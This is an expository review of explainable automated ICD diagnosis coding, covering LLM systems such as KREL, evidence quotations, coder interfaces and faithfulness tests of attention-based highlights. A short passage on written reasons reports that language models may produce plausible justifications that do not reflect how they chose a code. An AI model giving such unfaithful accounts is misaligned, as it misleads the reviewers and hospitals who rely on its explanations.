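In the simpler arrangement, the developer gives the model an existing code and asks it to justify that code, with a prompt such as "This patient has pneumonia, J18.9. Quote the text that supports the code." This wording implies that the record contains support. A sick patient's record nearly always mentions something that seems to fit, such as a cough or a course of antibiotics, so the model can produce a plausible quotation even when the code is wrong.

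Letting the model answer that it found no evidence for a code helps, because that answer would be a useful warning to a reviewer. *From Documents to Spans* did this for codes that the hospital had assigned in MIMIC-IV. The software found supporting text for 78.2% of them and reported no evidence for 20.6%. But human coders had chosen these codes, so the figures don't show how often the software would find no evidence for a model's wrong suggestion.

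In an evidence-first system, the model first lists the passages that may need a code, then looks for codes that fit them. It can still assign a wrong code, but only for a passage it has listed.

### How KREL works

In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence-first system that can choose from all 72,750 diagnosis codes in the American version of ICD-10. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read the record and make the final decisions, and smaller models to search for codes.

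GPT-4o first turns the discharge summary into a list of short queries, each with the passages it is based on and the section of the record they are in. For example, "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b", which is closer to the ICD's wording. The prompt forbids inferring a diagnosis from laboratory results, scans or drugs alone, so "metformin" by itself should not produce a query for diabetes.

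The software then searches for codes that match each query q. It converts the query and every code description into vectors and multiplies them to get a relevance score r(q, c) for each code c. The search starts with broad categories and moves down the ICD hierarchy. On the way down, each code's score combines its own relevance with the score of its parent c′:

S(c) = ½ S(c′) + ½ r(q, c)

If the parent scores 0.8 and the code's own relevance is 0.6, the code scores 0.7. A specific code in a well-matching category can therefore remain a candidate even if its own description matches less well. Another model reranks the results, and the software keeps at most 50 candidates per record.

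Next, KREL adds coding rules. For example, code D63.1, for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, has an instruction to code the kidney disease first. If D63.1 and N18.32, the code for stage 3b kidney disease, are both candidates, the software attaches a hint that links them. It also lists combination codes, which cover several conditions, when all the required component codes are among the candidates.

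Finally, GPT-4o receives the whole record with the queries, passages, candidates and rules. It labels each code it accepts "supported" if the record documents it explicitly, or "possible" if it is plausible but less explicit, and must give one or two short verbatim quotations per code. KREL outputs both supported and possible codes. Reviewers could check the "possible" codes more closely, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often codes with each label were right.

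KREL is only partly evidence-first. The passages from the first step come before the choice of code, but the prompt's answer format has GPT-4o write the code, then the label, then the quotations. Because a language model generates text in order, these quotations justify a code it has already chosen.

### KREL's accuracy and the test of its evidence

Chen and colleagues tested KREL on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III records in which experts marked the text that supports each code. The average list of codes shrank at each stage:

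| Stage | Codes per record | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 1% | 73% |
| After reranking | 49 | 11% | 62% |
| After the final check | 10 | 48% | 53% |

The search had already missed more than a quarter of the correct codes, and the final check can recover only a few combination codes. KREL's F1 was 0.51, against 0.32 for the best of the other language-model methods in the same test. On 500 MIMIC-IV summaries it was 0.39. It reached 0.70 on ACI-Bench, but with only 132 codes to choose from. When Chen and colleagues restricted the choice on MDACE to 350 codes, KREL scored 0.49 and PLM-ICD scored 0.48.

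The final check removes most of the wrong candidates. By rough arithmetic from these figures, GPT-4o checked about 335 right and 2,650 wrong candidates across the 61 summaries. It kept 286 of the right ones, or 85%, and 304 of the wrong ones, or 11%. It filtered far better than the imaginary reviewer in the earlier example with 100 suggestions. But there were so many wrong candidates that just over half of the codes it accepted were wrong.

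The coding rules made little difference overall. Without them, F1 fell only to 0.49, because just 30 of the 541 correct codes depended on the kind of rule KREL represents. KREL found 20 of those 30.

Chen and colleagues also tested the quotations, but only for the 286 correct codes. Each had at least one quotation, and in 90.6% of cases a quotation contained the mention that the annotators had marked. The test left out the 304 wrong codes because the annotators had marked no evidence for them. The prompt required quotations for those codes too, and a coder using KREL would have to use the quotations to decide which codes to reject, about half of the list. The study doesn't show whether the quotations would help.

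### Code Like Humans

*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025), which predates KREL, describes a system based on the procedure that the British National Health Service teaches its coders. Coders look up a term in the ICD's alphabetical index, which lists dozens of entries under "sepsis" alone, and then check the code they find against the full classification.

Four agents copy these steps, each using the same language model with a different prompt. The first extracts phrases that may need a code. The second selects matching index terms, which lead to candidate codes. The third compares the candidates with the record and the official guidelines for that ICD chapter. The fourth settles conflicts and produces the final list. Precision rose from 6% after the first step to 40% after the last, while recall fell from 62% to 47%.

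The largest version had a lower micro-F1 than PLM-ICD on MDACE (0.43 against 0.48) but a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.28 against 0.25). Those scores are for choosing among about 1,000 codes. With all 70,000, a smaller version had a micro-F1 of 0.32 and a macro-F1 of 0.14. When Chen and colleagues ran the system on the full list, it proposed about five codes per record, half as many as KREL, and its F1 was 0.29. It made fewer wrong suggestions than KREL (187 against 304) but missed more codes (416 against 255).

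For a reviewer, the larger difference is in the final output. Motzfeldt and colleagues describe the first agent as extracting verbatim snippets, but its prompt asks for a comma-separated list of "lead terms", the key words under which the index files a condition. The last agent writes some free-form reasoning and then a list of code identifiers, with no quotation attached to each code. A developer could store the intermediate results and trace each code back to a phrase, but the published prompts don't do this, so the final output omits the evidence the system found earlier.

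Newer models have made this design more accurate in some areas. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its F1 on rare codes in MIMIC-IV was 0.56, against 0.23 for PLM-ICD. On injury records, it scored between 0.01 and 0.03. This was because these records need several matching codes, such as those for the injury, its cause and where it happened, and the fixed sequence of steps failed to find them.

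Yock and colleagues then built an agent that decides when to search the index, look up a code or read the guidelines. It scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on the injury records with the same Claude model. The software rejects any code that the agent has not found in the official lists, which prevents it from inventing codes. The agent also has a verification tool, which retrieves the official entry for a code. The agent uses it to confirm that the code exists and to read its rules, but nothing compares a quotation with the patient's record. Across the six language models they tested, 74% to 95% of the wrong suggestions had passed through this tool. A reviewer who saw "verified" next to such a code could easily think it had been checked against the record.

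### Matching a quotation to the record

A language model prompted for verbatim quotations may still shorten a sentence, replace an abbreviation or write a line that the record doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues require exact quotations in KREL's prompt but describe no step that checks them against the record.

*VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, checks in several ways whether a quotation appears in the note. It looks for an exact character-by-character match, a match after normalising the text to remove trivial formatting differences, and the same words in an unbroken sequence. For looser matches, it calculates several similarity scores.

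One of these, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common version of the score is

2L / (m + n)

Suppose the record contains the seven-word line "No evidence of pneumonia on chest X-ray". A model that misquotes it as "Clear evidence of pneumonia on chest X-ray" shares six of those words in order, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86. An accurate paraphrase, "X-ray did not show pneumonia", has five words and shares only one in order, so it scores 2/12, or 0.17. A tool that accepted everything above 0.5 would therefore accept the misquotation and reject the paraphrase. *VERGE* also uses BERTScore, which compares vectors for the words and penalizes paraphrase less.

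Exact matching can still accept a quotation that reverses the note's meaning. "Evidence of pneumonia on chest X-ray" passes because it appears in that line word for word, apart from the capital letter. *VERGE* therefore checks clinical validity separately, and accepts a positive finding only if the quotation matches well enough and the finding is clinically valid. It sends anything else to another agent for correction, with the full note and a list of the problems.

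A coding tool could avoid some of these problems by using the model's quotation only to locate the sentence in the record, then displaying that sentence in full. *EviDx* (2026), a project on diagnosis, comes close to this. Its evidence must exist in the original case text, where a program highlights it. Physicians rated 507 of 515 such passages as relevant and useful. All the passages were for correct diagnoses, though, so the result provides little evidence about passages quoted for wrong ones.

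Developers can also make misquotation impossible. Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking*, trained a model to copy out the record and insert a code description after each medical mention. The software restricts the model's output to the exact text of the record and the titles of valid ICD-10 codes, so the model can't paraphrase the record or invent a code. It can still choose the wrong code, and on MDACE it did so for 43% of the mentions, even though it was given their locations.

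### Medical terms as evidence

That model is one of a family of entity-based systems, which find medical terms in the record and map them to codes. Many developers present the term as the explanation. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (DeYoung, Shing and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. In that system, commercial software from Amazon marks the medical conditions in a record and proposes codes for each. A language model then reads each term with the words around it and decides whether the code belongs on the bill.

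Ramirez-Arrabe, Martinez-Romo and Duque, in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, assign ICD codes in three phases. One model detects the terms, a second assigns codes when its confidence is high enough, and a third compares the remaining terms with the ICD's descriptions. Across four collections of Spanish and English texts, they report an average F1 improvement of 3.42% over earlier systems.

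In *Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025), software labels each medical term in a discharge summary as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about somebody else. It then discards the absent and hypothetical terms, along with normal findings, which reduces the median summary from 1,627 words to 353. A model closely related to PLM-ICD predicts the codes from this shorter version with a micro-F1 of 58.8, compared with 59.6 from the full text.

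This helps with negation. In "no evidence of pneumonia", the software should label "pneumonia" as absent and delete it before the text reaches the prediction model. In tests, the labelling model recognised 96.6% of absent terms, but only about 85% of possible ones. The highlights are also more complete. If AttInGrad highlights only the word "Heart", the software extends the highlight to the whole term, "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction", which contains the detail a coder needs.

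The term explains the code only if nothing else influenced the choice, though some developers argue that a system like this explains itself because the code comes from the term. A dictionary that always maps "frozen shoulder" to the same code uses only the term, but most newer systems use other information too. Barreiros and colleagues let their model use the rest of the document when it chooses a code, because this makes the codes more coherent. Douglas and colleagues' prediction model reads all the remaining terms together. When they shuffled the terms and headings, micro-F1 fell by 1.5 points and macro-F1 by 3.0, although every term was still there. The model was evidently also using each term's neighbours, which a highlight on one term doesn't show. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the evidence more plausible but does not directly address faithfulness.

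Not every code corresponds to a single term in the record. The anaemia code D63.1 requires both anaemia and kidney disease. Yock and colleagues point out that coders often have to add a code for the place of an accident because the guidelines require it, even though no phrase in the record prompts them to look for it.

### Genuine quotations for wrong codes

Even a real quotation, given in full and in context, can fail to support a code. In an example from DeYoung and colleagues, a father finds his seven-year-old son lethargic, with nausea and vomiting, after an overdose of Benadryl, an allergy drug. The software links the word "nausea" to the correct code for nausea, but the professional annotators marked that code as irrelevant to billing and the poisoning code as the main one. A reviewer who checks only whether the patient had nausea will accept a code that doesn't belong on the claim.

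*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often make this kind of mistake. For example, they assign a code for difficulty walking when the record also gives its cause, a displaced spinal disc. They also code conditions that a doctor only suspects, which the rules for outpatients discourage. According to the paper, too many codes are better than too few, since human coders can remove an extra code more easily than they can spot a missing one. This is reasonable if the coder does remove the extra code, but a genuine quotation such as "difficulty walking" may make that less likely, because the grounds for rejecting the code are a coding rule and a diagnosis elsewhere in the record.

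Douglas and colleagues examined the evidence for 200 wrong suggestions, which few researchers have looked at directly. The highlighted terms fully covered the code's description in 45% of cases and partly covered it in another 26.5%. In 17%, the evidence was insufficient, often because it named only a drug or device associated with the condition. In the remaining 11.5%, the evidence related to a code that the model had missed, which was similar to the one it suggested.

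Some of these suggestions were probably right, since Douglas and colleagues judged them against MDACE, whose annotators used fewer than half of the codes the hospital had assigned. The researchers suggest that the highlights could help coders find overlooked conditions. But where a suggestion was wrong and the highlight covered its description, the highlight gave the reviewer no reason to reject it. The highlights gave a fairly clear warning in, at most, the 17% of cases with insufficient evidence and the 11.5% that pointed to another code. A careful coder who also questioned the partial matches might have caught more than half.

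### Written reasons

A written reason goes further than a quotation because it is meant to explain why the model chose the code. Suppose the software writes, "Type 2 diabetes, because the patient takes metformin and follows a diabetic diet." The model may have chosen the code because it was at the top of the candidate list and then written a sentence that fits, and the text on the screen would be the same either way.

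Agents make this more likely because they use so much besides the patient's record. In one experiment, Yock and colleagues let their agents consult PLM-ICD's predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 then searched less on its own and did worse on rare codes. The predictions affected its output, but a reason that cited only the patient's record would leave them out. In another experiment, they removed from the prompt an instruction about the causes of injuries. For common codes in a small set of injury records, the F1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 0.32 to 0.09, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed the same. The two models could therefore give the same reason for a code while depending on different parts of the prompt.

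Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer. Motzfeldt and colleagues found that their third agent was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning first, especially with many candidate codes. This doesn't show that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. Motzfeldt and colleagues write that the reasoning of current models is not faithful, citing four papers from 2025, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They did not test this claim on medical coding.

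A researcher could test whether a code's position in the candidate list affects the model's suggestions by moving the code from the top to the bottom and leaving the record unchanged. If the model then stops suggesting the code, its position mattered, even if the written reason did not mention it.

A coder checking a single code doesn't need to know whether the written reason is faithful, because they can compare it with the record and the coding rules. Unfaithful reasons do more harm when a hospital reads a few hundred written reasons to find out where the software goes wrong. In the earlier example of the diabetes clinic's template, every reason might mention metformin, and the hospital would look for the fault in the wrong place.

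## How explanations are shown to coders and clinicians

A coder can check a quotation, a reason or a highlighted word against the record only if the software shows them together. Developers have tried several layouts, and one layout can expose an error that another hides. An invented discharge note shows how:

> Presenting problem: Fever for two days. Started antibiotics for suspected pneumonia.
>
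> Hospital course: Chest CT excluded pneumonia. Urine culture confirmed urinary tract infection. Hyponatraemia on day 2, treated with fluid restriction.
>
> Past history: Hypertension, on amlodipine.
>
> Discharge diagnoses: Urinary tract infection, hypertension.

The note supports three codes: N39.0 for the urinary tract infection, I10 for hypertension and E87.1 for hyponatraemia (low blood sodium). Suppose the software gives the infection a probability of 0.91, hypertension 0.88, pneumonia (J18.9) 0.56 and hyponatraemia 0.22. With a threshold of 0.40, it wrongly suggests pneumonia and misses hyponatraemia.

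### Words highlighted on a click

In the simplest display, the coder clicks a code and the software highlights words in the text. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a web tool that does this, built with records from National Taiwan University Hospital. The user enters the discharge diagnoses, and the tool returns the 20 most likely diagnosis codes and the 20 most likely procedure codes. The highlighting is on a separate tab for training new coders and marks the words whose attention weight exceeds a threshold.

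If a reviewer entered the whole invented note and clicked J18.9, a display like this might highlight "pneumonia" twice. The second mention follows the word "excluded", so a reviewer who looked at both would probably catch the mistake. But if the software lists only the codes above its threshold, the reviewer has no hyponatraemia code to click, and nothing draws attention to the sentence about it.

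The Taiwanese highlights come from a second model, separate from the one that suggests the codes. It receives the diagnosis text and the official definition of the code, and calculates which words in the text relate to the definition. This suits a trainee who wants to learn which words support a correct code. It is risky for a reviewer, because the second model picks out words that fit the code even if the first model chose the code for another reason.

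The developers also removed stop words before passing the text to the models. The standard stop-word lists in the two software libraries they used include "no" and "not". If they used those lists unchanged, the models would have received "no pneumonia" as "pneumonia", while the coder would still see the full phrase on the screen.

### A heatmap and similar patients

A heatmap colours the words of the record according to their scores, so the reviewer sees weak evidence as well as strong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, built a system for Chinese hospitals, CliniCoCo, that draws a heatmap for each code from label-wise attention. (Tools that forecast the next visit, such as Doctor XAI, point to a patient's earlier codes instead.)

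CliniCoCo also retrieves the most similar earlier records and shows their text and codes. These records are part of the prediction. The system finds the three nearest ones in a collection that coders have annotated, gives closer records more weight, and calculates what share of the total weight belongs to records with the code. It then combines this share with the model's own probability:

p = 0.7 × p_model + 0.3 × p_similar

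Suppose the model alone gave pneumonia a probability of 0.37, and all three similar patients had pneumonia. The combined probability would be 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.56. The code would be on the list only because of the other patients. The heatmap would not show this, because it comes from the model's attention, but the retrieved records would. They are a faithful explanation of their part of the prediction, and a reviewer who saw that the suggestion depended on them would have good reason to read the current note more carefully.

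Similar records can also remind a coder of a missed code. If one of the three patients had hyponatraemia, the coder might think to look for it in the current note. But this depends on luck, because the system retrieves records for their overall similarity, not for the codes the model missed.

### Linked quotations and written reasons

Some software links each code to a passage, so the coder can go straight to it. Gan and colleagues list such links among the features of existing commercial tools. A recent example is Symphony, a product of the Danish company Corti that developed out of Code Like Humans. *Symphony for Medical Coding* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) shows a sample screen with the evidence spans for its codes. Symphony extracts mentions of diagnoses and procedures before it looks for codes, so it has a passage to link to. In a test on MDACE, it provided at least one span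 for 98.9% of its correct predictions. This test left out the wrong predictions, as did the test of KREL's quotations.

If a model rewords a quotation, the link to the passage in the record can break. *From Documents to Spans* reports that this happened with its model, usually after minor changes to the wording. The interface should show when it can't locate a quotation, because a coder may otherwise assume that the text comes from the record.

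In the invented note, the link for J18.9 might lead to "Started antibiotics for suspected pneumonia". This is an accurate quotation of a complete sentence, but the coder still has to read on to learn that the CT scan ruled out pneumonia. The link helps the coder find text that supports the code, but not text that contradicts it, unless the software also links to the other mentions of pneumonia.

A written reason can give the coding rule as well as a quotation from the patient's record. On its product page, *Symphony for Medical Coding*, Corti promises "evidence excerpts and rule justifications" for its codes. A rule can help a coder find an error that the quotation alone would not reveal, but it can also make a wrong code more convincing. For example, American rules allow hospitals to code an inpatient's diagnosis as if it were established when doctors still suspect it at discharge. If a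 record mentions "suspected pneumonia" but doctors ruled it out before discharge, a reason that quoted those words and cited this rule would sound competent, even though the rule doesn't apply.

According to the same page, the software also explains every exclusion. This could help coders find missed codes, which most displays do not show. If the software had considered E87.1 and excluded it, the coder could read why and disagree. But if it had never extracted the sentence about hyponatraemia, it would have no exclusion to explain. A simple addition would be to mark every passage that the software extracted but did not use for a code.

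### From raw scores to highlighted words

Developers have to decide how to turn the scores into highlighted text, and their decisions can matter as much as the choice of explanation method.

The developer has to choose a cut-off for how much attention weight a word needs to be highlighted. The weights for a code add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.025 in a note of 40 words but 0.001 in a note of 1,000 words. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 might mark several words in the short note and none in the long one. The developer could instead mark the five words with the highest weights, but then every code gets highlights, even one with almost no support in the text. A heatmap has the same problem if it always gives the darkest colour to the highest weight in the note. Users then lose the useful warning that a pale or empty display would give when a suggested code is wrong.

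Another decision concerns word fragments. Many language models split long or rare words into pieces and score each piece separately. Suppose a model splits "hyponatraemia" into "hypo", "nat" and "raemia", with scores of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.04, and the cut-off is 0.10. If the software doesn't join the pieces, it highlights only "nat", which looks like a fault. If it joins them, the result depends on the method:

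| Method | Score for the whole word | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.18 | Yes |
| Take the highest | 0.12 | Yes |
| Take the average | 0.06 | No |

Adding the scores favours words with many pieces. These include many diagnoses, but also drug names and misspellings.

Repeated mentions can make a well-documented diagnosis look unsupported. If the model divides a total weight of 0.30 equally among six mentions of heart failure, each gets 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.10 hides them all. A condition mentioned once with a weight of 0.15 would be highlighted. Adding up the weights of identical terms before applying the cut-off solves this.

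The developer must then decide whether the software shows one mention or all of them. Showing one keeps the screen tidy, but in the invented note the reviewer needs the second mention of pneumonia to reject the code. Edin and colleagues point out that the experts who annotated MDACE did not mark every mention, so a developer who adjusts the display to match those annotations may show too few.

The last decision is how much surrounding text to show. A whole sentence is usually better than a single word, but the coder may also need the section heading. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* that coders should assign a code for an earlier condition only if it affected the current admission. "Hypertension" therefore needs more checking under "Past history" than under "Discharge diagnoses", and coders can't see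 that difference in a snippet without its heading.

### Confidence scores and missed codes

A confidence score can help reviewers find doubtful suggestions. In the invented note, pneumonia has a much lower score than the other two suggestions, so a coder with little time should check it first. Its score doesn't necessarily mean the code has a 56% chance of being right. A hospital would have to compare the software's scores with its coders' past decisions to find out how often codes with similar scores are correct.

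CliniCoCo has a slider from 0 to 1 with which the coder sets the threshold. Moving it changes the list for the invented note as follows:

| Threshold | Codes on the list | Wrong suggestions | Missed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Infection, hypertension | None | Hyponatraemia |
| 0.40 | Infection, hypertension, pneumonia | Pneumonia | Hyponatraemia |
| 0.20 | Infection, hypertension, pneumonia, hyponatraemia | Pneumonia | None |

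No threshold removes both errors, because the wrong code has a higher score than the missed one. But at a threshold of 0.20, the coder can click E87.1 and see the evidence for it. So a lower threshold lets the explanations help with a missed code, if the model gave that code some probability.

The Taiwanese tool always lists 20 diagnosis codes, which on average include about 87% of the correct ones. If a patient has three correct codes, at least 17 of the 20 are wrong. Gan and colleagues suggest grouping related codes to make long lists easier to handle. In another of their designs, the software first suggests only broad categories, then proposes detailed codes within the one the coder chooses.

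### Before or after reading the record

If the suggestions appear first, the coder can go straight to the linked passages and decide on each code. This is fast, but no link leads to the sentence about hyponatraemia. A coder who reads the note first has a good chance of noticing that sentence, and will know about the CT scan before seeing the suggestion of pneumonia. But reading takes time, and a coder in Scotland has only about seven or eight minutes per case, according to *Automated clinical coding*. Even in Scotland, where accuracy is high, coders under-code around 20% of common conditions, so reading the record first doesn't guarantee a complete list.

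Some interfaces let coders choose whether to read the record and form an opinion before seeing the system's codes. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* describes one at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The screen shows the record in up to 14 sections, with buttons for showing attention highlights, generating codes and saving the result, and a search bar for looking up codes by hand. The system saves its own codes, the coder's selections and the times of the operations, which could help a hospital study how the order of these steps affects the result.

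Gan and colleagues propose a stricter separation, in which the software waits until the coder has finished and then flags omitted codes that the model scored as very likely. This avoids interrupting the coder and keeps the software from influencing their first judgement. In the invented note, however, the software would not alert a coder who had overlooked hyponatraemia, because the model gave that code a score of only 0.22. A coder who had correctly left out pneumonia might also receive a mistaken alert if the hospital set the alert threshold as low as 0.50.

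### What coders say they need

Coders have told developers some of what they want, mostly in small studies of individual products. Gao and colleagues interviewed the coders and interns who had tried CliniCoCo in a nine-person pilot at one hospital. Chinese records contain a short list of disease names as well as longer free text, and the interviewees wanted the software to show the codes from each source separately, to make the predictions easier to understand and to fit the way they already worked. They also liked seeing similar records, which the researchers thought might be most useful to less experienced coders.

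The interviewees preferred a slightly lower threshold, even though it meant more suggestions to review. Gao and colleagues think the coders may have wanted more information because they didn't fully trust the system, and may also have wanted to spend less time searching for codes. These coders preferred rejecting extra wrong suggestions to searching for missed codes. The pilot's accuracy results are more direct evidence than the interviews of whether they did reject the wrong suggestions.

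Coders in Kaohsiung told Dai and colleagues that they rely mainly on the discharge diagnoses, and otherwise most often consult the medical history, operation note, pathology report and treatment course. An interface could arrange its evidence in this order. The best order may vary between hospitals, though, because the relevant information was more scattered in records from a second hospital, in Taitung. In the invented note, the discharge diagnoses mention neither pneumonia nor hyponatraemia, so a coder would have to look beyond them to resolve both errors.

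Satisfaction ratings are harder to interpret. In a trial at the Kaohsiung hospital, coders were less satisfied with a model that highlighted key terms than with BioMistral, a newer language model. But the highlighting model was also far less accurate, with an F1 of 0.22 on the trial's records against 0.75 for BioMistral, so the coders may have disliked its codes rather than its highlights.

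## Tests that remove or keep the highlighted text

To test whether the highlighted words affected the model's prediction, researchers edit the note and run the model again. Coders' opinions of a highlight can't show this. If the words mattered, the probability of the code should fall when they are removed and stay high when they are the only text left.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language tasks, defined two measures that researchers later applied to medical coding. For a note x, a code j and highlighted words r, they are

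sufficiency = p_j(x) − p_j(r)

comprehensiveness = p_j(x) − p_j(x without r)

Suppose a model gives a code a probability of 0.90 on the full note, 0.80 on the highlighted words alone and 0.30 on the note without them. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and lower is better because a small drop means the highlights contain nearly everything the model needed. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and higher is better because a large drop means the model depended on the highlighted words. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the probability rose when the highlighted words were removed, so those words are very unlikely to have been the reason for the prediction.

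Most explanation methods score every word, so the result depends on how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also scored words at random for comparison.

On movie reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the passages people had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores). On two of the other tasks, attention's comprehensiveness was barely above that of random scores. Attention was therefore often the more plausible but less faithful explanation.

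### The 2019 argument against attention

The dispute over attention had begun earlier that year. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Two of their tests used MIMIC discharge summaries, one to predict whether a summary had the code for diabetes and the other to predict whether a patient's anaemia was chronic or acute.

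They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word in turn. They used Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words two measures rank in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For summaries with the diabetes code, τ was 0.38 in both comparisons, so attention ranked about 69% of pairs in the same order as each alternative, compared with 50% expected by chance. For anaemia, τ was between 0.42 and 0.44.

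These figures come from a recurrent network, which mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This suggests that attention becomes a poor guide to the words once their vectors contain information from other words. But τ covers every pair of tokens in a summary of about 1,900, and much of the disagreement may involve words that no display would highlight.

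Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the model. In one negative movie review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. A heatmap of either set would look like an explanation, even though the two would highlight different words. Shuffling the weights at random also often changed the output very little.

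### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment that changed the attention weights. A trained model calculates these weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

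"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four experiments. The first forced the model to give every word equal weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but hardly at all for two news tasks. Where a model doesn't need attention, changing the weights reveals little about whether attention explains its predictions.

The second experiment trained the same model from eight random starting points. The attention weights for summaries without diabetes already varied a lot between runs, so the differences Jain and Wallace had produced were less remarkable than they seemed.

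For the third, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the recurrent network's attention weights to a simple model that read each word without its context. On diabetes, this model had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. Those weights evidently contained information about which words were useful.

Finally, they trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. On diabetes, one model matched the original's F1 of 0.775, although its attention differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible distance. When they trained more strongly for different weights, the resulting attention was a poor guide for the simple model on diabetes (0.503), but as good as the original attention on anaemia.

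The results support a limited use of attention. Its weights tend to indicate useful words, but two models can make the same predictions with clearly different highlights, so a reviewer cannot assume that the highlighted words were decisive. Different weights that gave the same predictions were hardest to find for summaries that had the diabetes code, probably because such predictions depend on a handful of words. This favours attention in coding, since a suggested code is also a prediction that the code applies.

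### Attention over clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the argument with hospital data. They predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 groups of conditions from MIMIC notes, and complications after hip or knee surgery from the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. In recurrent networks, the correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. The task closest to coding, predicting the 25 groups of conditions, tied with one of the surgery results for the lowest correlation. Most predictions also stayed the same under very different attention weights.

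In a new experiment, the researchers replaced the attention weights with fixed scores from a logistic regression, which gives each word the same importance wherever it occurs. For the groups of conditions, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The area was 0.85 when they trained the network with the fixed scores from the start, even though those scores often highlighted different words from the learned attention.

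Jain and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes. Their findings are weaker evidence about coding models such as CAML and PLM-ICD, which use label-wise attention to calculate a separate set of weights for each code. The network they tested calculated one set for all 25 groups of conditions. Most of their tasks were also forecasts, for which the relevant information is more spread out than a written diagnosis.

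### Edin and colleagues' comparison

Edin and colleagues filled much of this gap in 2024 by testing a modified PLM-ICD on discharge summaries. They replaced its label-wise attention layer with standard cross-attention, which made training more stable and still gave each code its own attention weights. They trained each version ten times and tested its explanations on 61 of the expert-annotated MDACE summaries.

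Their formulas differ slightly from those in *ERASER*. They divided each drop by the original probability, so the invented example would score 0.11 for sufficiency and 0.67 for comprehensiveness. They counted a rise in probability as zero. They also replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, and averaged the results over different numbers of words up to 100. For the model with standard training, the average scores were:

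| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with marked evidence (F1, %) | Codes without any highlight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 64.7 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Attention times its own gradient | 0.77 | 0.28 | 34.8 | 16.0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.75 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
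| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.18 | 31.2 | 9.1 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 41.5 | 3.0 |

Attention rollout combines the attention from all layers of the network. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a neutral input. AttInGrad multiplies the attention scores by the input-times-gradient scores.

Attention did much better here than the 2019 dispute might suggest. Masking the words it ranked highest reduced the probability by 82% on average, compared with 3% for random words. But attention gave low scores to some words that the prediction depended on, so when Edin and colleagues kept only its top words, the probability fell by 29%, compared with 17% to 19% for the gradient methods.

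AttInGrad had the best comprehensiveness and the best match with the marked evidence, but the gradient methods were slightly better on sufficiency. AttInGrad's advantage over attention in comprehensiveness, 0.86 against 0.82, is small compared with the variation between training runs. Its clearest practical gain was that it produced fewer empty explanations. It left one code in 33 without a highlight, compared with about one in five for attention.

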